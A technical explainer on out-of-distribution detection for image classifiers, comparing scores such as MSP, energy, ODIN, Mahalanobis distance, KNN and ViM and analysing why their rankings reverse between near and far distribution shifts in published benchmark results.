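# Why novelty detectors change rank between near and far distribution shifts

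## Near shifts, far shifts and the scores that detect them

Novelty detection, usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in machine learning, is the task of recognising inputs unlike those a neural network was trained on. An image classifier with ten classes assigns one of its ten labels to any picture, even one that belongs to none of the classes, and often with high confidence. A novelty detector runs alongside the classifier and scores how unlike the training data each input is. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark for comparing such scores, tested nearly 40 methods and found none that performed best on every dataset.

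Novelty detectors change rank partly because some novel inputs closely resemble the training data and others hardly do, and a score that outperforms another on one kind can do worse on the other. To tell whether two detectors have really changed rank, we need to know what each one computes, how researchers evaluate it, and what makes an input near or far.

### From an input to a score

A classifier works in two stages, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, write as an encoder followed by a linear layer. The encoder, which is nearly all of the network, turns an input $x$ into a vector of activations $h(x)$, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. These are the features. The linear layer multiplies them by one weight vector per class and adds a constant, which yields one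 raw score per class, the logits:

$$f_c(x) = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The class probabilities add up to one for every input, so a classifier of animals and vehicles must divide 100% of the probability among animals and vehicles even when the input is a photograph of a house number.

A detector adds a score $s(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$. In the convention of Zhang and colleagues, a higher score means a more novel input, and the detector flags the input when $s(x) \ge \lambda$. The formulas below all follow this convention, though some methods reverse it, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. One can set the threshold without novel examples, for instance so that 95% of in-distribution inputs (inputs of the kind the network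 trained on) score below it. A gate is a rule that lets an agent act only when the score is below the threshold; otherwise the agent stops or calls for help.

### Scores from the logits

The oldest and simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class. A low MSP suggests a novel input, so the novelty score is its negative. The maximum logit score skips the softmax and takes the largest logit directly. Energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced as a novelty score, pools all the logits:

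$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_c p_c(x), \qquad s_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_c f_c(x), \qquad E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

If a three-class classifier gives an input the logits (4, 1, 0), their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3. The MSP is 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94. With the temperature parameter in the energy formula set to 1, the negative energy is the logarithm of 58.3, about 4.07. A second input with logits (2, 1.5, 1) has an MSP of about 0.51 and a negative energy of about 2.68.

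| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 4 | 4.07 |
| (2, 1.5, 1) | 0.51 | 2 | 2.68 |
| (14, 11, 10) | 0.94 | 14 | 14.07 |

All three scores rate the second input as more novel than the first, but they differ on the third. Its logits are those of the first row with 10 added to each. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the MSP stays the same, while maximum logit and energy both change. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, distinguishes the two kinds of score by whether they keep the overall size of the logits, which softmax normalises away and energy preserves.

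Whether that size helps detect novelty is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues illustrate the case that it does with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. They compared one CIFAR-10 image with one image from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The MSPs were nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. They also show that the logarithm of the MSP equals the energy plus the maximum logit. In-distribution inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so these differences partly cancel when the two terms are added.

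The sign of the energy score is often confused. Under the formula above, novel inputs should have higher (less negative) energy. Valdenegro-Toro says they have lower energy, which is correct only for the negated score.

### Scores from the features

Other detectors ignore the logits and measure how far an input's features lie from the training features. Mahalanobis distance (MD) starts from the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much training features vary around their own class mean:

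$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_i - \mu_{y_i})(h_i - \mu_{y_i})^\top, \qquad \mathrm{MD}(x) = \min_c\, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training inputs, and $h_i$ and $y_i$ are the features and class of the $i$-th. The inverse of $\Sigma$ rescales each direction by its usual spread. Suppose there are only two features, uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25 within classes. An input two units from the nearest mean along the first feature gets a distance of 4/4 = 1. An input two units away along the second gets 4/0.25 = 16. The same displacement counts sixteen times as much in a direction where members of a class barely differ. (A later variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance, measured from the training set taken as one group.)

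Not all papers that report a "Mahalanobis" result compute this score. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) fits a separate covariance to each class and adds a term for the volume of each class's cloud of features. Separate covariances follow the shape of each class more closely, but each is estimated from far fewer images. In CIFAR-100, a hundred-class companion to CIFAR-10, each is estimated from 500 images instead of 50,000.

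K-nearest neighbours (KNN) makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It stores the training features, usually after scaling each vector to length one, and takes the distance to the $k$-th closest:

$$s_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert}$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored vector.

ViM combines information from features and logits. It first finds the main directions along which the training features vary, then measures the length of the part of a new input's features that lies outside them. It rescales that length to the size of a typical logit and appends it to the real logits as the logit of an extra class for novel inputs. The softmax probability of this class is the novelty score. An input can therefore score high because a large part of its features lies outside the main directions, because none of its ordinary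 logits is large, or both.

### Grading a detector

Most comparisons use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random novel input scores as more novel than a random in-distribution input. If three in-distribution inputs score 1, 2 and 5 and three novel ones score 3, 4 and 6, the novel input scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 78%. Chance level is 50%. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which makes it convenient for research but somewhat less relevant to a gate, which operates at a single threshold.

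FPR95 does fix a threshold. It is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, so its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive. Liu and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positive. Their threshold lets 95% of ordinary inputs through, and FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector misses. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) do the same in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark. In the second version, Zhang and colleagues instead count novel inputs as positive, so the threshold catches 95% of novel inputs and FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged as novel.

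The two conventions can give very different FPR95 values for the same detector. Suppose 90% of the novel inputs score above every in-distribution input and the remaining 10% score below every one. FPR95 is 10% under the first convention. It is 100% under the second, because catching 95% of the novel inputs means lowering the threshold below every in-distribution score. The AUROC is 90% in both cases. Anyone comparing FPR95 figures across papers needs to check which convention each paper uses, since the metric's name does not indicate it.

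The choice of metric can also change which detector ranks higher. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on SVHN images, energy did much better than MSP on FPR95 (35.6% versus 48.5%) but slightly worse on AUROC (91.0% versus 91.9%).

### Four ways to sort near from far

Winkens and colleagues call a shift near when the novel and familiar inputs are meaningfully similar, and far when they are unrelated. For a system that detects disease in medical images, a patient with an unusual combination of pathologies is a near shift, and a completely broken sensor is a far one. They expect near shifts to be more common in practice. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) had already measured a statistical distance between pairs of image datasets and concluded that detection gets harder as the datasets become more similar. Similarity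 is a matter of degree, but a benchmark needs separate groups, which researchers have formed in at least four ways.

Yang and colleagues classify datasets as near or far by the kind of shift they contain. A semantic shift is a change in what an image shows, meaning a class absent from training. A covariate shift is a change in how images look, such as blur or drawing style. Near datasets contain only a semantic shift, while far datasets add an obvious covariate shift. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near because both collections consist of small photographs of particular objects, while handwritten digits and close-ups of textures are far. The rule is easy to apply but leaves a good deal to judgement. Far datasets also mix two changes, and Yang and colleagues report the complaint that early benchmarks rewarded detectors for picking up superficial differences in style.

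**By confusion.** Winkens and colleagues wanted a number instead of a judgement, and proposed the confusion log probability (CLP). They train five classifiers on the familiar and the novel classes together, with labels for both. They then take held-out images of the novel classes and average the probability $c_k(x)$ that the five classifiers assign to each familiar class $k$:

$$\mathrm{CLP} = \log\left( \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{k \in \text{familiar}} c_k(x) \right)$$

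where $D$ is the set of novel test images. A value close to zero means that even classifiers with training examples of the novel class mistake it for a familiar one. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the CIFAR-100 class "leopard" has a CLP of −1.93, which corresponds to a 15% chance of confusion (CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs). "Oak tree" has −5.34, or about 0.5%. Across all hundred classes the values run from −7.4 to −0.8, so the standard example of a near dataset contains classes that are nothing of the kind. For SVHN they run from −12.1 to −7.6.

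Researchers using CLP still have to choose the threshold between near and far shifts. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, set it by hand at −6.5 and got the opposite labels for the two CIFAR pairings. They used smaller classifiers, and their formula takes each familiar class separately instead of adding them up as the original does. The second difference probably matters more, because with a hundred familiar classes, each one's share of the confusion is bound to be small.

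**By distance in another network's embeddings.** CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, places pictures with similar content close together in its feature space. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier computed four distances between datasets in that space and used a clustering algorithm to sort the datasets into three groups, near, mid and far. Three versions of CLIP largely agreed on the order of the datasets, except on the one distance that relies on text. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for locating objects within images, also used CLIP similarity and defined near, far and "farther" groups. Using an outside network keeps the grouping independent of the features of the classifier under test, which matters when some of the detectors measure distance in those same features. However, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge, similarity in CLIP's feature space need not match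 the classifier's mistakes.

The number of groups the shifts are split into also affects the ranking. For one type of network trained on CIFAR-100, they found that eight detectors statistically tied for first place on far shifts when there were two groups. With three groups, the middle group had a single winner and the far group had two, one of which was ViM.

For ImageNet, the usual large-scale test, Zhang and colleagues sorted novel datasets into near and far groups by how well detectors perform on them. They judged that sorting by meaning would be ambiguous because ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied. The near group contains the datasets that are harder for detectors: SSB-hard, drawn from 980 further categories of a larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO, 5,879 images that its makers picked by hand. The far group contains iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), Textures and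 OpenImage-O, which are easier. The benchmark uses "near" and "hard" interchangeably.

The "near" label on ImageNet thus depends partly on how detectors perform, so near shifts are harder there by construction, which cannot count as a finding. Grouping datasets on which the common detectors do badly may also favor a detector that works on an unusual principle, since nobody selected the datasets for its failures. Later work can easily overlook this role of detector performance. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, 2026) describes the OpenOOD groups simply by similarity to the training data, which fits the CIFAR benchmarks better than the ImageNet ones. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, sorts the datasets paired with ImageNet by meaning and puts iNaturalist and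 OpenImage-O in the near group.

| Familiar data | Novel data | Labels in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near (Yang and colleagues, Keshtmand and colleagues); near and far mixed (Winkens and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near (Yang and colleagues, Winkens and colleagues); near and far mixed (Keshtmand and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Far (Zhang and colleagues, Winkens and colleagues); mid (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier) |
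| ImageNet | iNaturalist | Near (Valdenegro-Toro); far (Zhang and colleagues) |

### What counts as a rank reversal

A rank reversal occurs when detector A beats detector B on near shifts and loses to it on far shifts, with the network and its training data unchanged. In terms of AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_A(\text{near}) > \mathrm{AUROC}_B(\text{near}) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{AUROC}_A(\text{far}) < \mathrm{AUROC}_B(\text{far})$$

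The metric has to be the same for near and far shifts, because changing the metric alone can easily swap two detectors' ranks. The gaps between detectors' scores also have to exceed the variation between training runs, which was a few tenths of a point in the experiments of Winkens and colleagues.

The claim that detectors change rank differs from the familiar claim that near shifts are harder. If every detector loses ten points on near shifts, the order stays the same, so the best detector on far shifts is also the best on near shifts. The order reverses only if some detectors lose much more than others.

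In results that Winkens and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 classifiers, one detector beats MSP on both near and far data, while another beats it only on far data. MSP reaches an AUROC of 86.4% when the novel data is CIFAR-100, the nearer dataset, and 89.9% when it is SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. A Mahalanobis detector reaches 88.2% and 99.1%, so it leads MSP on both, but its lead shrinks from 9.2 points on SVHN to 1.8 on CIFAR-100. A third detector, which uses Gram matrices to compare patterns of correlation inside the network's hidden layers, reaches 79.0% and 99.5%. It beats MSP by almost ten points on SVHN and loses to it by more than seven on CIFAR-100.

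The apparent reversal may well be real, but differences in the networks or the tuning could explain some of it. The rows of the comparison do not all come from one network, and the Mahalanobis detector, unlike MSP, was tuned on labelled novel images. A controlled test would compute every score from the same trained network on the same images.

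## Rankings across image datasets: sixteen pairs and the OpenOOD benchmark

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared MSP, Mahalanobis distance and ODIN on 16 pairs of image datasets, computing all three scores from the same trained networks. No score won on every pair. OpenOOD v1.5 later ran a similar comparison with larger images and far more detectors. Both experiments contain rank reversals between near and far shifts, as well as cases where one detector wins on both kinds of shift, but their results for Mahalanobis distance differ sharply.

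### Two datasets in the plane

Tajwar and colleagues built two small artificial datasets to show that a change of rank can come from the data alone, without a bug or bad setting. Every input is a point in the plane, and each dataset has two familiar classes and one group of novel points. One score is the MSP of a linear classifier. The other is the distance to the nearest training point, which is KNN with $k = 1$ on the raw inputs. Both methods classify all the familiar test points correctly.

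In the first dataset, the familiar classes are tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the novel points cluster around (6.5, 6.5), about 12 units from the centre of the nearest class. Distance therefore separates novel from familiar points with an AUROC of 100%. MSP gets 0% because it rates every novel point as more familiar than every familiar one. A linear classifier grows more confident the farther a point lies from the boundary between the classes. If the boundary runs midway between the two familiar clusters, their centres are about 5.7 units from it and the centre of the novel cluster is about 17.7 units away.

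The second dataset puts the novel points between the classes. One familiar class has nine points on a circle around (−5, −5) and six stragglers near (−0.8, −0.8). The other has fifteen points on a circle around (8, 8). Ten novel points lie around the origin, closer to the boundary than any familiar point, so MSP reaches 100%. Distance gets 32.5%, worse than chance, because the stragglers lie only about 1.1 units from the centre of the novel group, while neighbouring points on the nine-point circle are 1.7 units apart. A familiar test point on that circle is therefore usually farther from its nearest training point than a novel point is.

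These datasets are simplified, exaggerated versions of a far shift and a near shift, and they prove only that a reversal is possible. The 32.5% AUROC on the second dataset also depends on using the distance to the single nearest point. When Tajwar and colleagues instead averaged the squared distances to all the points in each class and took the smaller of the two averages, the AUROC rose to 100%. Each average equals the squared distance from the class mean plus a constant for the spread of the class, so this score is more similar to Mahalanobis distance than the nearest-point score is. The second dataset is therefore better read as evidence against nearest-neighbour scores than against feature-distance scores in general.

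### What ODIN adds to MSP

ODIN makes two changes to MSP, both introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It first divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$S_c(x; T) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

With $T = 1$, the largest of these values is the MSP. With $T = 1{,}000$, the probabilities are nearly equal, but their tiny differences are still enough to rank the inputs. The MSP depends mostly on the gap between the largest logit and the second largest, while the ranking at high temperature depends almost entirely on the gap between the largest logit and the average of the others.

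This helps when some familiar classes resemble each other. A CIFAR-10 classifier gives a photograph of a dog a high logit for "dog", one nearly as high for "cat", and much lower ones for "car" and "truck". For a novel image, one logit may stand out while the rest bunch together. Suppose the logits for dog, cat and truck are (5, 4, −6) for the dog and (3, 1, 1) for the novel image. The MSPs are 0.73 and 0.79, so MSP wrongly rates the dog as more novel. The largest logit exceeds the average of the others by 6 for the dog and by 2 for the novel image, so the high-temperature score puts them in the right order. (Like MSP, it ignores the overall size of the logits.)

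ODIN's other change is to alter the image slightly before scoring it. It shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(-\nabla_x \log S_{\max}(x; T)\big), \qquad \log S_{\max}(\tilde{x}; T) \approx \log S_{\max}(x; T) + \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x \log S_{\max}(x; T) \rVert_1$$

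The approximation shows that the score rises more for images with larger gradients. In-distribution images tend to have larger gradients, so the shift widens the gap between their scores and those of novel images.

The original experiments chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each novel dataset, using 1,000 of its images. As *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, this gives each novel dataset its own $\varepsilon$. A deployed detector can't be tuned this way, because nobody knows in advance which novel inputs it will receive.

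Even with that help, ODIN gained little on near shifts. One experiment used a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. When the other 20 classes served as novel data, ODIN raised the AUROC from MSP's 76.6% to 77.8%. On cropped pictures from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it raised the AUROC from 83.4% to 96.2%, and on random noise from 80.4% to 99.6%. ODIN ranks above MSP on all three, but its lead is only 1.2 points on the nearest data.

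Tajwar and colleagues found that the best $\varepsilon$ depends on the novel images used for tuning, whereas the ODIN experiments had suggested that the choice hardly matters. For their CIFAR-100 classifier, the best $\varepsilon$ was zero when the novel images came from CIFAR-10 or from STL-10, which has almost the same classes as CIFAR-10. It was between 0.005 and 0.01 for SVHN, TinyImageNet and LSUN (pictures of scenes), so altering the image helped only on the more distant datasets. In their main comparison they therefore fixed $T$ at 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ at zero, and "ODIN" in the counts below means temperature scaling alone. These settings lower ODIN's AUROC considerably on some pairs. On SVHN, for example, it is 81.2%, compared with 96.2% when SVHN images are available for tuning.

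### Sixteen pairs of image datasets

Tajwar and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The novel images came from the other two of these datasets and from STL-10, CelebA (celebrity faces), TinyImageNet and LSUN. They dropped two pairs of training and novel datasets that shared too many classes, which left 16. They computed all the scores from the same networks, averaged over three runs, and then repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training images.

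| Pairs won, out of 16 | All training data | A tenth of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance over MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis distance over ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| ODIN over MSP | 14 | 13 |

With all the training data, Mahalanobis distance looks like the best of the three, but the count overstates its lead because it weights narrow and wide wins equally. Seven of its 14 wins over MSP are by 1.2 points or less. Six of those seven come from the SVHN classifier, for which all these scores lie between 94.8% and 97.0% on every novel dataset.

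The two losses to MSP are more informative. Both occur with the CIFAR-100 classifier, on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the two novel datasets closest to its training data. The AUROCs for a selection of pairs show how the ranking changes with distance:

| Familiar data | Novel data | MSP, all data | Mahalanobis, all data | MSP, a tenth | Mahalanobis, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 75.3 | 61.0 | 55.3 |
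| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 79.4 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 82.7 | 86.9 | 66.1 | 50.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.7 | 88.1 | 55.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 89.7 | 77.8 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0 | 95.1 | 60.5 | 89.7 |

With the CIFAR-100 classifier trained on all the data, MSP leads Mahalanobis distance by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by 7.4 on SVHN. The ranking does not reverse with the CIFAR-10 classifier, where Mahalanobis distance leads by 3.0 points on the near dataset and 0.1 on the far one.

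A reversal does appear for CIFAR-10 when the classifier is trained on only a tenth of the data. Mahalanobis distance then loses to MSP by 5.1 points on CIFAR-100 and beats it by 29.2 on SVHN. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the general decline of Mahalanobis distance to the difficulty of estimating its covariance matrix from so few images. That is plausible, but the networks also got much worse. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79% to 37%, so the features changed along with the covariance estimate.

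The results with a tenth of the data also show that detector rankings can differ between far datasets. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, Mahalanobis distance beats MSP by 26.5 points on house numbers but loses to it by 15.2 on scenes, although neither dataset resembles photographs of single objects. An average over far datasets can hide such a difference.

### How OpenOOD v1.5 sets up its comparison

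Zhang and colleagues compare detectors on four image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (all 1,000 classes) and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset that needs less compute). For each CIFAR collection, the near group consists of the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group consists of MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures and Places365 (scenes). Both ImageNet collections use the near and far groups described earlier, which Zhang and colleagues formed based on how hard each dataset was for detectors.

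The OpenOOD benchmark uses an 18-layer ResNet trained three times on each of the three smaller collections, and a pretrained 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet-1K. Most of the scores are post-hoc, meaning they apply to a finished classifier without retraining it, so differences between these post-hoc scores cannot come from the network. The reported AUROC for a group is the plain average over its datasets.

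Zhang and colleagues made their comparison cleaner than earlier ones in two ways. They removed novel images that showed familiar classes, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. They also left out the resized copies of LSUN and TinyImageNet used in much earlier work, because resizing had left visible artifacts that make detection trivial. Six of the 16 pairs tested by Tajwar and colleagues use those copies. Mahalanobis distance beats MSP on eight of the other ten.

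OpenOOD tunes detectors with adjustable settings, such as the number of neighbours in KNN, on separate validation images whose classes do not appear in the test. MSP has no settings to tune. This procedure is far stricter than tuning on the test datasets, but it may still bias the results slightly, because the validation images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, one of the far datasets, and those for CIFAR come from Tiny ImageNet, one of the near ones.

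The table gives near and far AUROC for eight of the post-hoc scores.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 / 91.10 | 81.05 / 79.67 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 76.46 / 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
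| ODIN | 82.87 / 87.96 | 79.90 / 79.28 | 80.27 / 91.71 | 74.75 / 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 / 89.72 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| KNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 74.98 / 81.70 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 78.20 / 80.58 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |

### Where the rankings cross

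On ImageNet-1K, KNN scores 4.9 points below MSP on near shifts and about as far above it on far ones. ViM scores 3.9 points below MSP on near shifts and 7.5 above it on far ones. Someone who saw only the far results would choose ViM over MSP and get a worse detector for novel classes that resemble familiar ones.

ViM and MSP also switch order on CIFAR-100, where ViM trails by 5.3 points on near shifts and leads by 3.9 on far ones. This is the strongest single case in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR datasets by their content, so the "near" label does not depend on how detectors perform. The result comes from three training runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.62 points. The tuning images came from a near dataset, which should, if anything, have helped ViM on near shifts, where it lost.

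KNN's results on CIFAR-100 are less clear-cut. It ties with MSP on near shifts, at 80.18% against 80.27%, so its win over MSP on far shifts isn't a reversal. Its ranking against maximum logit does reverse, since KNN trails by 0.9 points on near shifts and leads by 2.7 on far ones.

The choice of comparison detector also matters on ImageNet-1K. MSP is unusually weak on far shifts there, which explains part of KNN's apparent strength. Compared with maximum logit instead, KNN still trails by 5.4 points on near shifts, but its lead on far shifts shrinks from 4.9 points to 0.6. A lead that small means little with only one trained network. ViM leads maximum logit by 3.1 points on far shifts, so its ranking still reverses under this comparison.

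In Zhang and colleagues' results, two logit-based scores, ODIN and MSP, also change rank between near and far shifts. ODIN uses only the logits and the gradients of the softmax. On ImageNet-1K, it loses to MSP by 1.3 points on near shifts and beats it by 4.2 on far ones. The same reversal occurs on ImageNet-200 and, by a small margin, on CIFAR-100. An explanation of the rank changes therefore has to cover differences among logit-based scores, as well as any tendency for logit-based scores to suit near shifts and feature-distance scores to suit far ones.

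### Where one detector wins on both

On CIFAR-10, KNN beats MSP by 2.6 points on near shifts and 2.2 on far ones. ViM also beats MSP on both, though by only 0.7 points on near shifts. A researcher who tested these three scores on CIFAR-10 alone would have no reason to suspect a reversal, even though CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of small photograph and the networks have the same design.

The benchmark results also cast doubt on an older apparent reversal. In the results that Winkens and colleagues collected, the detector based on Gram matrices beat MSP on SVHN but did worse than MSP on CIFAR-100. When Zhang and colleagues computed both scores from the same CIFAR-10 networks, the Gram detector reached 58.66% on near shifts and 71.73% on far ones, well below MSP on both. The reversal therefore didn't hold for far shifts in general, though the far figure averages four datasets and the detector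 may still do well on SVHN.

ASH (activation shaping) has the highest near and far figures of any post-hoc score in the benchmark's main ImageNet-1K results, with 78.17% on near shifts and 95.74% on far ones. It sets most of a late layer's activations to zero and simplifies the rest. Given activations of 6, 4, 1, 1 and 0, for instance, it might keep only the first two and give them the same value. The altered activations continue through the remaining layers, and the detector computes its score from the resulting logits. ASH does not need stored training features for comparison.

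A related method, ReAct, limits unusually large activations, and it too beats MSP on both groups on ImageNet-1K, with 77.38% and 93.67%. So a better detector on far shifts need not be a worse one on near shifts. But the success of ASH depends heavily on the setting. On CIFAR-10 it falls more than 12 points below MSP on both groups. On ImageNet-200, with the same novel datasets as ImageNet-1K but fewer familiar classes and a smaller network, it loses to MSP by 1.0 point on near shifts and wins by 3.8 on far ones. The detector with no trade-off on one benchmark has an ordinary rank reversal on another. (ASH also does much worse on transformers, a different type of network.)

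### How Mahalanobis distance got its reputation for far shifts

In OpenOOD v1.5, Mahalanobis distance scores below MSP on both near and far shifts in all four collections, so their ranking does not reverse. On CIFAR-10 it trails by 3.8 points on near shifts and by 1.0 on far ones, where its standard deviation between runs is 1.4 points. On ImageNet-1K it trails by 20.6 points on near shifts and 11.0 on far ones. The larger deficit on near shifts is consistent with how papers often describe Mahalanobis distance, as strong on far shifts and weak on near ones. A later section traces the weakness on near shifts to the covariance matrix.

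The reputation goes back to Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), who introduced Mahalanobis distance as a novelty score for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They argued that softmax probabilities can be high even for inputs far from the decision boundary, as happens in the first planar dataset of Tajwar and colleagues. Distance in feature space should catch such inputs. In their main experiment, they trained two types of network on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and tested each network on three novel datasets. Their detector beat both MSP and ODIN in all 18 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN, the AUROCs were 75.8% for MSP, 85.6% for ODIN and 98.2% for their detector.

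That detector was more than the plain distance in the last layer. Like ODIN, it first altered the image slightly, in this case to bring its features closer to the nearest class. It also measured the distance in several layers and combined the results with weights from a logistic regression. To set the size of the alteration and the weights, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each pair of familiar and novel datasets. The logistic regression learned from labelled examples of the very kind of novelty it would later have to detect. Their results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN show how much each addition contributed:

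| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MSP | 89.88 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer only | 93.92 |
| ODIN, tuned | 96.65 |
| Mahalanobis distance with altered image | 98.30 |
| Mahalanobis distance in several layers | 98.37 |
| Mahalanobis distance with both additions | 99.14 |

The plain score beat MSP by four points but lost to the tuned version of ODIN.

Because novel images may not be available for tuning, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment, tuning instead on adversarial images, which are familiar images with small changes designed to make the classifier err. Their detector still scored highest in every comparison, so its advantage didn't depend entirely on tuning on novel images. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, though, much of the advantage disappeared. The detector's AUROC fell from 98.4% to 84.4% on SVHN and from 98.2% to 82.3% on LSUN, where ODIN scored 81.9%.

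The choice of datasets also limits what the experiment can establish. The main comparison does not pair CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, the standard near shift, so it could not show whether the method does worse there. Six of its nine dataset pairs used the resized images that OpenOOD v1.5 later excluded.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the multi-layer version, choosing its settings on separate validation classes. On ImageNet-1K, it did even worse than the plain score, with 49.67% on near shifts and 67.52% on far ones. Lee and colleagues provide good evidence for a detector that is given examples of the novel data, but much weaker evidence for the plain distance that later papers usually mean by "Mahalanobis".

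This still leaves a conflict with Tajwar and colleagues, who used only the last layer, did no tuning on novel images, and found Mahalanobis distance ahead of MSP on most pairs. The excluded datasets cannot explain the conflict. With Mahalanobis distance, their CIFAR-100 classifier reached an AUROC of 75.3% on CIFAR-10, while the near average in OpenOOD v1.5, taken over CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, was 58.69%. If the score had also reached 75.3% on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD, it would have needed about 42% on Tiny ImageNet, well below chance, to produce that average. A difference in the features is a more likely explanation. Tajwar and colleagues trained a 34-layer network for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network for 100. Neither experiment isolates the cause, but the score depends so much on the network that its rank can't be fixed.

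### Near and far results rise together, up to a point

On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found that near-shift and far-shift AUROCs rise roughly in proportion across detectors, with slower progress on near shifts. They suggest that near shifts are harder and that researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far datasets. Because the two AUROCs rise together, strength on near shifts does not always come at the expense of strength on far ones.

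The proportionality comes mainly from the difference between detectors that work and those that hardly do. Across the 19 post-hoc scores with ImageNet-1K results, the correlation between near and far AUROC is 0.90. Four of those scores have a near AUROC below 62%: both versions of Mahalanobis distance, the Gram detector and RankFeat. Among the other 15, the correlation is −0.08. Poor detectors are easy to identify from far results, but those results are almost no help in predicting which of the good ones will do best on near shifts. With only 15 detectors and one network, this comparison could easily miss a moderate correlation in either direction.

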